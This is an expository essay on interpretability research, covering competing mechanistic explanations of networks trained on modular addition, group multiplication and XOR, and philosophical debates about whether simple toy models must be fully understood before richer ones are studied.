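In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each can be undone. The whole-hour turns of a clock hand form a group, as do the 120 ways of reordering five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two operations from a group and output their combination.

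Their explanation uses representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one operation after the other. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for combining a and b and then undoing c. This score is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing the right answer leaves everything where it started.

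For a clock, the matrices are rotations whose entries are cosines and sines, and the trace is 2cos(A + B − C), twice the formula that Nanda and colleagues found. Their trigonometry had looked specific to addition, but it now appeared to be one case of a general method.

In the main network trained on five-card shuffles, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the remainder did not hurt performance. One family, the sign representation, records only whether a shuffle is equivalent to an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general method in networks trained on seven groups, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different families, and different numbers of them. The researchers had expected the networks to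 tend to learn the simplest families, but they often didn't. They concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general behave on the task.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for shuffles of five and six items and arrived at a different algorithm. On their account, the network checks many simple conditions, such as whether the item that started in one position ends up in another, rather than multiplying matrices.

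A single neuron can do most of the work for one such question. Suppose two shuffles take place one after the other. The card reaches its target exactly when the place where the first shuffle leaves it is the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to the target. The neuron adds two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle puts the card and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five places. The other depends on the place from which the second shuffle fills the target, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the same places. The sum is zero when the places match and not otherwise. These neurons output zero for any negative sum, which makes some mismatches look like matches, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed catches those. Twenty-five questions, one for each starting place and target, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards. (The technical name for the set of shuffles that send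 a given card to a given place is a coset.)

The two accounts could rest on much the same data because any quantity that depends only on where one card goes is a combination of entries from the standard matrices, plus a constant. A researcher who looks for the standard representation will therefore find it even in a network that stores only card positions. Deleting that representation will ruin the network's performance whichever account is correct. Chughtai and colleagues' removal tests were sound evidence that the network needs this information, but they could not show whether it multiplies matrices or compares positions.

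Stander and colleagues reported that working out why the two interpretations diverged took extensive effort, and that confidence is incredibly difficult to achieve even in a setting this simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both accounts had left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and offered a third that unifies them. The researchers tested this account by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy, and the proofs strongly supported it for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the new account either.

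### Revisions since 2025

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split exactly into smaller moduli this way, but a network can approximate the method. A neuron with frequency 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, since 59/15 is about 3.93, and groups of neurons with different spacings narrow the possibilities to one. The researchers found this pattern both in a Clock network and in one of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released.

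Whether networks have one algorithm for modular addition or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is, as with bubble sort, and both descriptions can be true. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The remainder account may better explain what all these networks have in common.

Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency rather than a few, and took this as a sign of a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to their use of a frequency analysis suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network reduces multiplication to addition using logarithms. For example, when the modulus is 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the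 remainder of a power of 3 divided by 7. The remainder is 2 for 3², 6 for 3³ and 5 for 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5.

The same paper describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. That is fair for networks that use circles, but not for Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks. Researchers also keep finding new settings for the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, to do modular addition with pictures instead of number tokens. The model showed grokking and used periodic features and trigonometric identities, much as the 2023 transformer had. This result confirmed an old finding in a new kind of network, whereas the Pizza had overturned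 a common reading of that finding. Nobody could have known in advance whether a new setting would confirm earlier work or change how it was understood.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In the cases so far, further evidence could at least sometimes settle the matter, because the Clock and the Pizza predict different scores and the measured scores favoured one or the other. The matter is harder to settle when several explanations pass every test that researchers normally apply. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* investigated how often this happens, using networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations.

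The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Even XOR has more than one natural program. One program checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and returns true if either holds. The two programs have different intermediate variables, so they are different hypotheses about what happens inside the network.

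The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that was consistent with the neurons' activity. This gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked from the program to the network, as DAS does. They tested by hand two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a network of this depth, and found 159 ways of placing a formula's variables in the network with an IIA of exactly 1, including some for each formula.

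*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls most of these explanations incompatible, meaning they posit different gates or put the same gates in different neurons. The count leaves out trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. Some of the variety may still be harmless. If a network has spare neurons, two of its circuits may each be able to compute XOR alone, even if the whole network relies on only one of them. Spare neurons can't account for all of the 159 placements, though, because those placements passed a test that intervenes on the intact network.

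The task's small size may explain much of the result. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from small random noise, there are only sixteen pairs of base and source inputs for testing a variable. So few swaps can't rule out many programs. By this reasoning, the simplest tasks provide the weakest evidence for choosing between explanations, even though they make them easiest to check.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with programs. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. But when they kept the network at three neurons per layer and trained it to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then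 didn't change significantly. So a larger network allows more rival explanations, while a more demanding task seems to reduce their number, up to a point.

As a partial check on whether the problem affects only toy networks, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* allows that large language models might be different but argues that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

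The rival explanations can differ in more than wording. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a follow-up, compares circuits that come from different but defensible choices of analysis and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable. At least for those circuits, the choice between explanations makes a practical difference.

### A map that can match anything

Those counts came from searching particular networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a general proof. If researchers may use any alignment map they like, then under five assumptions any program that solves a task is a perfect match for any network that solves it. The assumptions are these:

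- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text and of digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different hidden activity in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the program.
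- **Success.** The network solves the task.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the network loses no information about its input, so that every input produces different activity. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activity, work out the values of the program's variables, and put them in separate coordinates so that they can be swapped. After a swap, the map can return whatever activity will make the rest of the network give the output that the program predicts. The match is perfect even though the map has run the program and the network's activity has only identified the input.

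The assumptions are fairly reasonable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a proof that transformers with random starting weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore computer rounding. The paper acknowledges that some networks violate the assumption about reachable outputs.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps on hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. With a rotation, the obvious program fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, as in the original DAS study. With a flexible non-linear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network holds its variables. With the most flexible map, IIA exceeded 0.8 even in a network with random weights.

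They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task about names. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The program for this task has one variable, which records the order of the names. Of the four models tested, the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, and the two smaller ones did not. Yet non-linear maps aligned the program perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. For the largest model, a sufficiently flexible map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

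On hierarchical equality, one program, which just stores the first object, stayed at an IIA of about 0.5 under every map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they trained, since the network does seem to retain that object's identity.

### Ways of narrowing the choice

An obvious remedy is to restrict the map. When the map is limited to a rotation, the Pythia results look much more sensible, because IIA rises during training roughly as the model's performance does. But a rotation can only find variables that the network stores in straight directions, and there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Restricting the map also isn't a complete safeguard. In the counting networks, a linear map matched two different programs almost equally well. In the Pythia experiments, even the rotation sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's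 accuracy on the task, which suggests that fitting the map had supplied some of the skill. The researchers are inclined to think the models encode this variable linearly, but they admit that they can't justify this intuition formally.

Testing the map on new cases is a stronger check against this kind of cheating. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes its theorem as relying on an extreme form of overfitting, in which the map fits only the known cases. When the researchers fitted a non-linear map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. The names had to be new, because the same kind of map had done well on unseen sentences that reused familiar names. An ordinary random split would therefore not have exposed the overfitting. This test cannot help with XOR, because there are no new inputs to try.

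Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that simplicity could not single out one explanation in its experiments. It also questions whether one extra gate is a good reason to reject an otherwise perfect account. Some evidence also suggests that simplicity is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Chughtai and colleagues expected their networks to learn the simplest families of matrices, but the networks often learned more complicated ones. Simplicity might still be a good reason to prefer one description of a mechanism over another, but we can't use it to determine which of two mechanisms a network contains.

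The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Physicists do this with classical mechanics, which gives the same predictions whether they formulate it in terms of forces or energies. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, we may not need it to be the only one. This works well as long as the explanations give the same predictions wherever the predictions matter. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answer to every sum, so someone who tested only the answers could have accepted both indefinitely. They can be told apart because they differ in which sums become fragile when part of the network is missing. It therefore makes sense to look for a measurement on which explanations differ before accepting several of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* similarly recommends testing each explanation against several criteria rather than relying on one score.

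### Where would the work stop?

New work on modular addition was still appearing in 2026, although a reasonable person could have declared the task exhausted in early 2023. Nanda and colleagues then had a formula, removal tests and a complete list of inputs, and further study might have seemed unlikely to change anyone's mind. The Pizza algorithm followed within months, and the remainder account appeared in 2025. If researchers had to finish this task before studying anything harder, they could not yet have started.

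A defender of the rule could answer that the revisions have been getting smaller. Every later study of the networks that use circles and a handful of frequencies has kept them in its account, and recent papers have mostly connected or extended earlier accounts. That seems right, and it suggests that researchers could exhaust a task within set limits. They could fix the type of network, the range of inputs, the level of detail and the kinds of map they allow, and then ask whether anything within those limits still surprises them. For standard one-layer transformers doing modular addition, described in terms of circles and frequencies, there may already be no surprises left. But researchers choose these limits, and they found both the Pizza and the logarithms by changing one of them. The rule to exhaust a task doesn't specify which limits to use, so it doesn't determine when to stop.

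The non-uniqueness of explanations is a good reason to keep studying some simple cases. A network must be tiny for researchers to list tens of thousands of explanations and find that a respected test doesn't distinguish between them. Anyone who proposes a better test should try it on such a network first, since a test that can't reduce the number of explanations for XOR is unlikely to do better on a language model.

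But this is a poor reason to wait. The 45,702 explanations of the XOR network already fit the data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not eliminate many of them. A stricter test might, and the experiment with several logic gates suggests that a task that demands more of the network might too. A researcher who stays with the simplest task until one explanation remains may be using the task whose evidence is least able to rule out the others.

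## Does a more complex program give more understanding?

Even if no simple task can be exhausted, simple programs might still be the better ones to study, because people understand them better. The argument for this is older than interpretability, and it comes from people who build models of minds, markets and cities:

1. We build a model of something because we can't follow the thing itself.
2. A model gives understanding only to someone who can grasp it.
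3. Adding detail makes a model harder to grasp.
4. A model with every detail would be as hard to grasp as the thing itself.
5. So beyond some point, adding detail reduces understanding, even if it makes the model more accurate.

McClelland, one of the three researchers behind the counting study, defends most of these steps for the study of human thought in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science* (2009). He sees a model as a way to find implications of an idea that are too tangled to work out by thought alone. He retells a story by Jorge Luis Borges about mapmakers who keep adding detail until their map is as large as the territory, and using it is no easier than exploring the land. McClelland argues that faster computers won't remove this problem, because even if we could simulate every particle in a brain, we would still have to simplify to understand it.

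John Dutton and William Starbuck stated that as a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes less understandable. Simulation researchers call this Bonini's paradox, after the business professor Charles Bonini. Neural networks are an unusually literal example. Grant and colleagues point out that the code defining a network always matches it perfectly, but that code is what we wanted to explain.

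The philosophers of science Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model when the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model. Grasping might mean being able to picture how the modelled system will behave. They contrast two models from social science. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of agents live on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid soon separates into blocks, although no agent has a preference for segregation. Peter Hedström's model of youth unemployment in Stockholm has 87,924 agents, with ages, marital statuses and work histories based on real data. The philosophers think nobody is likely to grasp Hedström's model, so it fails one of their conditions for understanding.

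Hedström's model is hard to understand because its agents differ in many ways that affect the outcome, not because there are so many of them. A Schelling grid with 87,924 agents would be no harder to grasp than one with forty, because they would all follow the same rule. Similarly, bubble sort can have infinitely many variables and still be easy to learn. An extra variable adds little difficulty if it repeats a familiar pattern, but it may add a lot if it interacts with all the others.

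The argument also doesn't establish how complex a program can get before it becomes harder to understand. Page, Thompson and Koehler (2021), in *Sic Semper Simulation*, warn that too little detail can limit a model's usefulness, while too much can make it harder to understand and validate. Most of the programs that researchers have matched to networks are probably far from too detailed. The Up-Down counting program, for example, has two variables, and a third would hardly make it harder to understand.

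### Adding just enough

McClelland's own models show both the benefits and the drawbacks of simplifying. In the 1970s, many psychologists thought of a mental task as a series of stages, each of which finished before the next began. They tested for separate stages by checking whether delays added up. If one change to a task slowed people's responses by 40 milliseconds, another slowed them by 30, and both together slowed them by 70, psychologists took this as evidence that the changes affected two separate stages.

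McClelland built a model in which no stage waits for another. Each unit's activity *a* moves towards a value *v*, which the previous stage sets, at a rate *k*:

da/dt = k(v − a)

Information therefore passes through all the stages continuously. Yet when McClelland changed the rates of two stages, their effects on response time were still generally additive, so the psychologists' test could not show that the stages were discrete. He could establish this because he let information flow in only one direction and made each unit respond to a plain weighted sum of its inputs.

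These simplifications also caused problems. McClelland had looked only at average response times. When another psychologist, Ashby, examined how the times were distributed, the model proved inadequate. McClelland suspects he oversimplified the sources of random variation, though he leaves the question open.

McClelland did find the cause of a similar failure in another of his models, which describes how people recognise letters and lets information flow in both directions. A critic, Massaro, showed that the model didn't fit the measured effects of combining two factors, and blamed the two-way flow. McClelland found the same misfit in very simple and very complex versions, and changing the number of units didn't help. The model fitted once he added random variation to the processing, with the two-way flow still in place.

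In this case, a more complex model did give more understanding, but only because the addition corrected a specific fault. McClelland recommends adding "just enough additional complexity". For a neural network, this could mean adding a variable or step to a program when the network differs from it in a particular way. For example, adding the counting LSTM's extra step at the trigger to the Up-Down program would make the program slightly more complex, but it would describe that network better.

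A toy model is easier to extend when we can use a theory to work out what to add. Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, and autonomous if it doesn't. A model of the Earth orbiting the Sun with no other planets is embedded, because we can use Newton's mechanics to put the other planets back. Schelling's model is autonomous. People can improve autonomous models too, but they have to adjust them against data. In one model of incomes, for example, pairs of agents pool all their money and divide it at random. When other researchers let the agents hold back some savings, the model matched real incomes more closely.

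By this standard, most programs for neural networks are autonomous. The proof that shallow transformers can't carry a running count along a long sequence is a rare case where researchers can use theory to rule out a kind of program. For most tasks, they have nothing comparable to guide them from a simple program to a richer one.

### What if the problem is the evidence?

The strongest objection to the argument from simplicity comes from Sullivan (2022). In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, and not by the model's complexity. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that others commonly echo this view.

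Schelling's model illustrates her point. It showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but for years nobody had evidence that such preferences affected where people actually lived. Researchers tested this in the early 1990s and found limited support. Only then could the model help explain any real city, though it had not become more complex.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are equally hard to see into:

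- **Melanoma.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding of which moles need attention.
- **Disease prediction.** Another network, trained on the medical records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 conditions. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than disease.
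- **Sexual orientation.** A third network guesses people's orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures.

All three networks are equally opaque, but the first gives much more understanding than the third, so opacity can't explain the difference. The comparison supports Sullivan's claim, although the cases also differ in subject and in the quality of their data.

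Sullivan's argument needs adjusting before it applies to interpretability. She asks whether we can use a network to understand something else, such as disease. She grants that opacity can prevent us from understanding how the network itself works, which is what interpretability researchers want to know. For them, the network is the target and the symbolic program is the model. Evidence from interchange interventions and other tests links the two.

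A simple program, however easy it is to read, does not explain a network without evidence that the two match. The Up-Down program helps to explain the recurrent networks that count. The same program did not match the two-layer transformers, so it describes only a way they might have counted.

A successful match to a toy network doesn't establish whether the result applies to other networks. Without evidence on that, the toy network gives what Reutlinger and colleagues call how-possibly understanding of the others. It shows a way they could work, but not that they do work that way. This can still be valuable. Grant and colleagues present their recurrent networks as a proof of principle that a network can develop variables for numbers without seeing number symbols or having counting built in. One such network is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible, even if larger networks work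 differently.

Sullivan accepts that knowing only a model's inputs and outputs would give us very little understanding. But she argues that we can often ignore details below the level of our question, as someone using Schelling's model can ignore the programming language in which it runs. So she agrees with Reutlinger and colleagues that a model needs both supporting evidence and someone who can follow the model at some level. For symbolic programs, though, complexity also affects the evidence, because a program with more variables takes more work to test.

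### A million possible swaps

In an interchange intervention, each of a program's intermediate variables either keeps its value or takes its value from the source run. A program with k such variables therefore has 2ᵏ subsets that a researcher could swap. The Up-Down program has two variables, the Count and the Phase, so it has four subsets: neither, the Count alone, the Phase alone, and both. The Up-Up program has three variables and eight subsets.

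The table shows how quickly the work grows, assuming 1,000 input pairs per subset and a computer that can run 1,000 swaps per second.

| Intermediate variables | Subsets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35,000 years |

These figures apply only when all the new values come from one source run. If each variable could take its value from either of two source runs, it would have three options instead of two, so twenty variables would give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

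Testing one variable at a time would take much less work, but it can mislead. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, describes a study that demonstrated a similar problem in a network with a single hidden neuron. Silencing one neuron or connection at a time did not accurately show how the network worked, so the researchers proposed silencing several at once.

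Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose a network stores the same fact in two places and answers "true" if either place holds "true". The fact is true in the base run and false in the source run. If we replace the value in only one place with the value from the source run, the other place still holds "true" and the answer stays the same. Replacing both values changes the answer to "false", so testing each place separately could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

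Researchers can still avoid testing every subset. A program with twenty variables has 190 pairs, so testing every single variable and every pair takes 210 experiments. Researchers can also sample subsets at random. If a proposed match fails on 1% of the subsets, a random sample of 300 will miss every failure only about 5% of the time. But if the match fails on just one of the million subsets, a sample of that size has roughly a 1 in 3,500 chance of finding the failure.

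The structure of the program matters as well. Suppose a program adds up a list by computing twenty running totals before the answer. If we swap several of those totals, only the last one swapped affects the result, because the program computes everything after it from that total. The roughly one million subsets of totals we could swap therefore lead to at most 21 different predictions for any pair of inputs.

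Modules can save even more work. Sullivan notes that engineers build software in modules so that they don't all have to know how every part works. If twenty variables fall into four modules of five, a researcher could test the 32 subsets within each module and then the 16 subsets of the modules' outputs, for a total of 144 subsets instead of 1,048,576. This works only if the network's modules affect one another through their outputs alone, which the researcher has to check too.

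Complexity therefore doesn't rule out a well-supported match. Researchers can test every subset with the Up-Down program, but with more complex programs they rely more on sampling and on assumptions about structure. More complex programs also allow more swaps, and each swap is another test that a wrong program could fail. McClelland stresses that a good fit shows only that the evidence hasn't ruled a model out. By that standard, a complex program that passes many varied tests may have better support than a simple program that had few ways to fail, as long as the alignment map wasn't flexible enough to create the match by itself.

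### Trying a method on a toy first

Simple cases can also expose bad methods. The essay in The Transmitter argues that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear at scale. We also lack independent knowledge of how large models work, so we can't easily tell whether a method has found anything real in them. The essay therefore recommends developing methods on toy models and then building up.

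This seems right as a rule of thumb, and the single-neuron study supports it. If silencing parts one at a time can mislead us about a network with one hidden neuron, we shouldn't trust it on a network with billions of connections. But success on a toy problem doesn't show that a method will work at scale. For example, searching through every subset of variables works well with two variables but becomes impractical with forty.

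Some methods work on more complex programs but not on toy ones, which supply too little material. For instance, XOR offers no way to test an alignment map on new inputs, so anyone who kept only the methods that work on XOR would have discarded a useful check.

The essay may also overstate how well toy models provide ground truth. It describes them as highly interpretable, but the tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests. A small network is easier to search than a large one, but we don't necessarily know which program it runs unless someone built it to run a particular one. When the program is unknown, we can confidently reject a method whose result clearly contradicts what we can measure, but we can be less confident that a method is right because it returns a plausible program.

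### Who thinks simple cases must be finished first?

These arguments support starting with simple cases, which is a much weaker claim than that researchers must finish them first. McClelland writes that different questions call for different simplifications, so on his view there is no single simple case to finish, and he doesn't propose such a requirement. Reutlinger and colleagues value toy models partly for helping scientists build less simplified ones.

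The essay in The Transmitter comes closer, since it recommends an order of work for developing methods. But it doesn't say how well researchers must understand a toy model before moving on, and it praises the researchers behind the single-neuron study for later applying their method to a model with 56 billion parameters. It also suggests that toy models may be all neuroscience needs, which goes further than the strict rule in implying that some researchers may never need larger models. That suggestion is mainly about simple laboratory tasks, though, and the essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as deep visual networks building up from edges to shapes to objects.

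The forum post *the pea the mouse and the llm* defends studying small networks trained on logical formulas and calls them interpretability's first proper laboratory, but accepts that some mechanisms in the most advanced models may never appear in small ones. Its argument supports doing this work, but doesn't show that other work should wait until it is finished. Grant and colleagues give more practical reasons for studying counting: psychologists have studied it in people of many ages, and its variables are well defined. These are good reasons to choose the task, but they don't imply that researchers should study it before other tasks.

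It is unclear whether anyone defends the strict rule. Referees and authors sometimes debate such questions in peer review, and the counting study has a public review forum on OpenReview. The positions described here are all milder, and their supporters could accept work on richer programs now, as long as researchers kept testing their methods on simple cases.

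## What is lost by staying with simple tasks?

If nearly everyone accepts that researchers may study richer programs before finishing simple tasks, the remaining disagreement is about how much they lose by staying with simple tasks. Time spent on these tasks is worthwhile if the results carry over to richer programs, but some critics think many will not. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made a version of this argument about psychology experiments in 1973, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made another about AI programs later that decade.

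### Small findings that do not add up

Newell (1973) wrote *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* as a commentary on the papers at a psychology symposium. He praised the experiments but asked whether thirty more years of similar ones would produce a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, each of which had led to many follow-up studies. He also listed 24 either/or questions that drove the research, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel.

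Newell thought that such questions were almost never settled. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's series and then the other's than to report the items pair by pair. Psychologists had argued for 18 years, in hundreds of papers, about why this happens. A new explanation had just come out, and Newell was confident that it would not end the argument.

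Newell thought part of the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods. An average over several methods may show a neat regularity that describes none of them. One speaker, David Klahr, had measured how quickly people take in small numbers of objects. Each extra object seemed to take 66 milliseconds, but this fell to 25 when he looked at one person's responses and left out those that involved eye movements. Newell's rule was never to average over methods. He also complained that most theories left out the control structure, which determines what operation comes next. Without it, someone can always suggest another way people might have done the task.

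Averaging results across networks can hide differences in how they solve the same task. The Clock and the Pizza are two methods for modular addition, and an average over networks of both kinds would describe neither method. The average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for "(a and b) or c" was similarly misleading.

But the psychologists Newell described had much weaker evidence than interpretability researchers have. He compared their position to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of its programs, without seeing any code. Interpretability researchers can read every value in a network, run it again and give copies to their critics. Later accounts of modular addition have also built on earlier ones, so work on a simple task can accumulate.

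Findings about toy networks are also harder to unify than Newell's phenomena, which all belonged to the human mind and so might one day fit into a single theory of it. A recurrent network that counts and a transformer that does modular addition are separate objects, each trained from scratch. Findings about the two might contribute to a theory of how networks learn, but they don't combine to explain any one network.

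One of the three remedies Newell proposed was to build complete models, including the control structure, that can carry out the task themselves. Symbolic programs already meet most of this requirement. The Up-Down program does the counting itself, unlike his colleagues' flow diagrams, which Newell objected could not perform the tasks they described.

Newell's second proposal was to choose a single complex task and explain all of it. He gave as a partial example a thesis by Donald Dansereau, who modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. The model needed half a dozen or more quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number in or out of memory. Dansereau measured these in separate small experiments rather than adjusting them until the model fitted. Newell suggested chess as another target, though the choice of task mattered less to him than making every study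 bear on the same one. He admitted that he knew of no complete success, but thought this was because nobody had really tried.

The third proposal was to build one program that could do many tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), Newell spent much of his later career on this idea, working on a general problem-solving system called SOAR until his death in 1992. The tiny logic-gate networks offer modest support for his reasoning, since training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fitted it. Large language models suit this proposal especially well because each already does many tasks.

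Small studies can still be useful. Dansereau's were useful because he had learned from the larger model what to measure. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a language model tracks nested brackets has a good reason to study counting in a small network, and a better idea of which details matter.

### From blocks to bargaining

Newell thought that AI was better than psychology at building on earlier work, and one of his examples was Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU. It held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and could carry out commands, answer questions and work out what the word "it" referred to. Dreyfus used the same program to argue that AI had made no progress of the kind that mattered.

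In a 1979 essay reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that SHRDLU was more general than earlier programs but denied that it was a step towards everyday understanding. A user could tell SHRDLU that the blue pyramid was hers, and it could then answer questions about what she owned. But as Herbert Simon had pointed out, it did so by checking whether an object had the tag "owned". It couldn't look for a receipt, or treat a request to move someone else's box differently from a request to move the user's own.

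Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led this line of research at MIT, called such simplified domains micro-worlds. They acknowledged that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false of the real one, but they hoped to build many micro-worlds and learn how to join them. In one of their examples, a child called Janet offers her lollipop for another child's ball. To follow this, a program would need to know about time, ownership, persuasion, and how the value of food compares with that of toys, among many other things. Minsky and Papert thought this list was long but finite. Hubert Dreyfus called that belief totally unjustified, because he thought bargaining makes sense only against the background of the rest of human life. He and his brother Stuart later concluded in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that micro-worlds could not be combined into the everyday world.

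Another philosopher, John Haugeland, illustrated the difficulty in 1985 by imagining someone offering SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in the program's vocabulary, and each attempt to define it introduces another word that isn't there either. *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes its author making the same offer to Claude, a language model, after asking it to imagine a blocks world. Claude recognised the offer, pointed out that it had no way to accept a squirt gun, and volunteered to add a red block anyway.

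We can learn little about how the model works from one informal conversation, but in it a machine does handle the sort of exchange that Haugeland had in mind. Engineers got there by training very large networks on text, not by joining micro-worlds. So the critics seem to have been right that micro-worlds were a poor route, but that never showed that no other route existed. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert had made a similar complaint about an earlier paper by Dreyfus, accusing him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that there wasn't one. The complaint would also apply to someone who argued that nobody can extend explanations of toy networks because nobody has managed it yet.

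Dreyfus granted that physicists often start with simple, isolated systems and gradually make their models more complex. He thought this works in physics because simple and complex systems share the same basic elements and laws. Whether interpretability is more like physics or SHRDLU therefore depends on what small and large networks have in common. A two-layer transformer and a large language model both rely on attention and weighted sums, but they may not run the same programs, since a deeper transformer could carry a running count further than a shallow one.

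Researchers choose simple tasks such as counting and modular addition because short programs for them exist, so explaining more of these tasks will not show how often short programs exist elsewhere. The Dreyfus brothers note that a neural network's hidden units may, but need not, represent features that a person would recognise. They also suggest that some everyday skills may have no theory behind them, only a great many learned cases. If so, a network with such a skill might not match any short program.

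One important difference from SHRDLU is that interpretability researchers already have large models, so they can check at any time whether a finding from a small network holds in a large one. SHRDLU's builders were trying to create a system that understood language, and they had no finished system to compare their work with.

Haugeland thought the work on micro-worlds had value. He credited Winograd and his colleagues with the important discovery that the world can't be divided into independent fragments. But researchers learned this by trying to go beyond the blocks world, and they probably would not have learned it from further work on SHRDLU's conversations about pyramids.

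### First steps

Dreyfus also objected to the idea that programs lie on a continuum, with each new one understanding slightly more than the last. He argued that some of the relevant words, such as "answer", apply either fully or not at all. In his view, a program that doesn't know it has answered a question hasn't answered it even a little. He later borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of assuming that early success makes final success likely.

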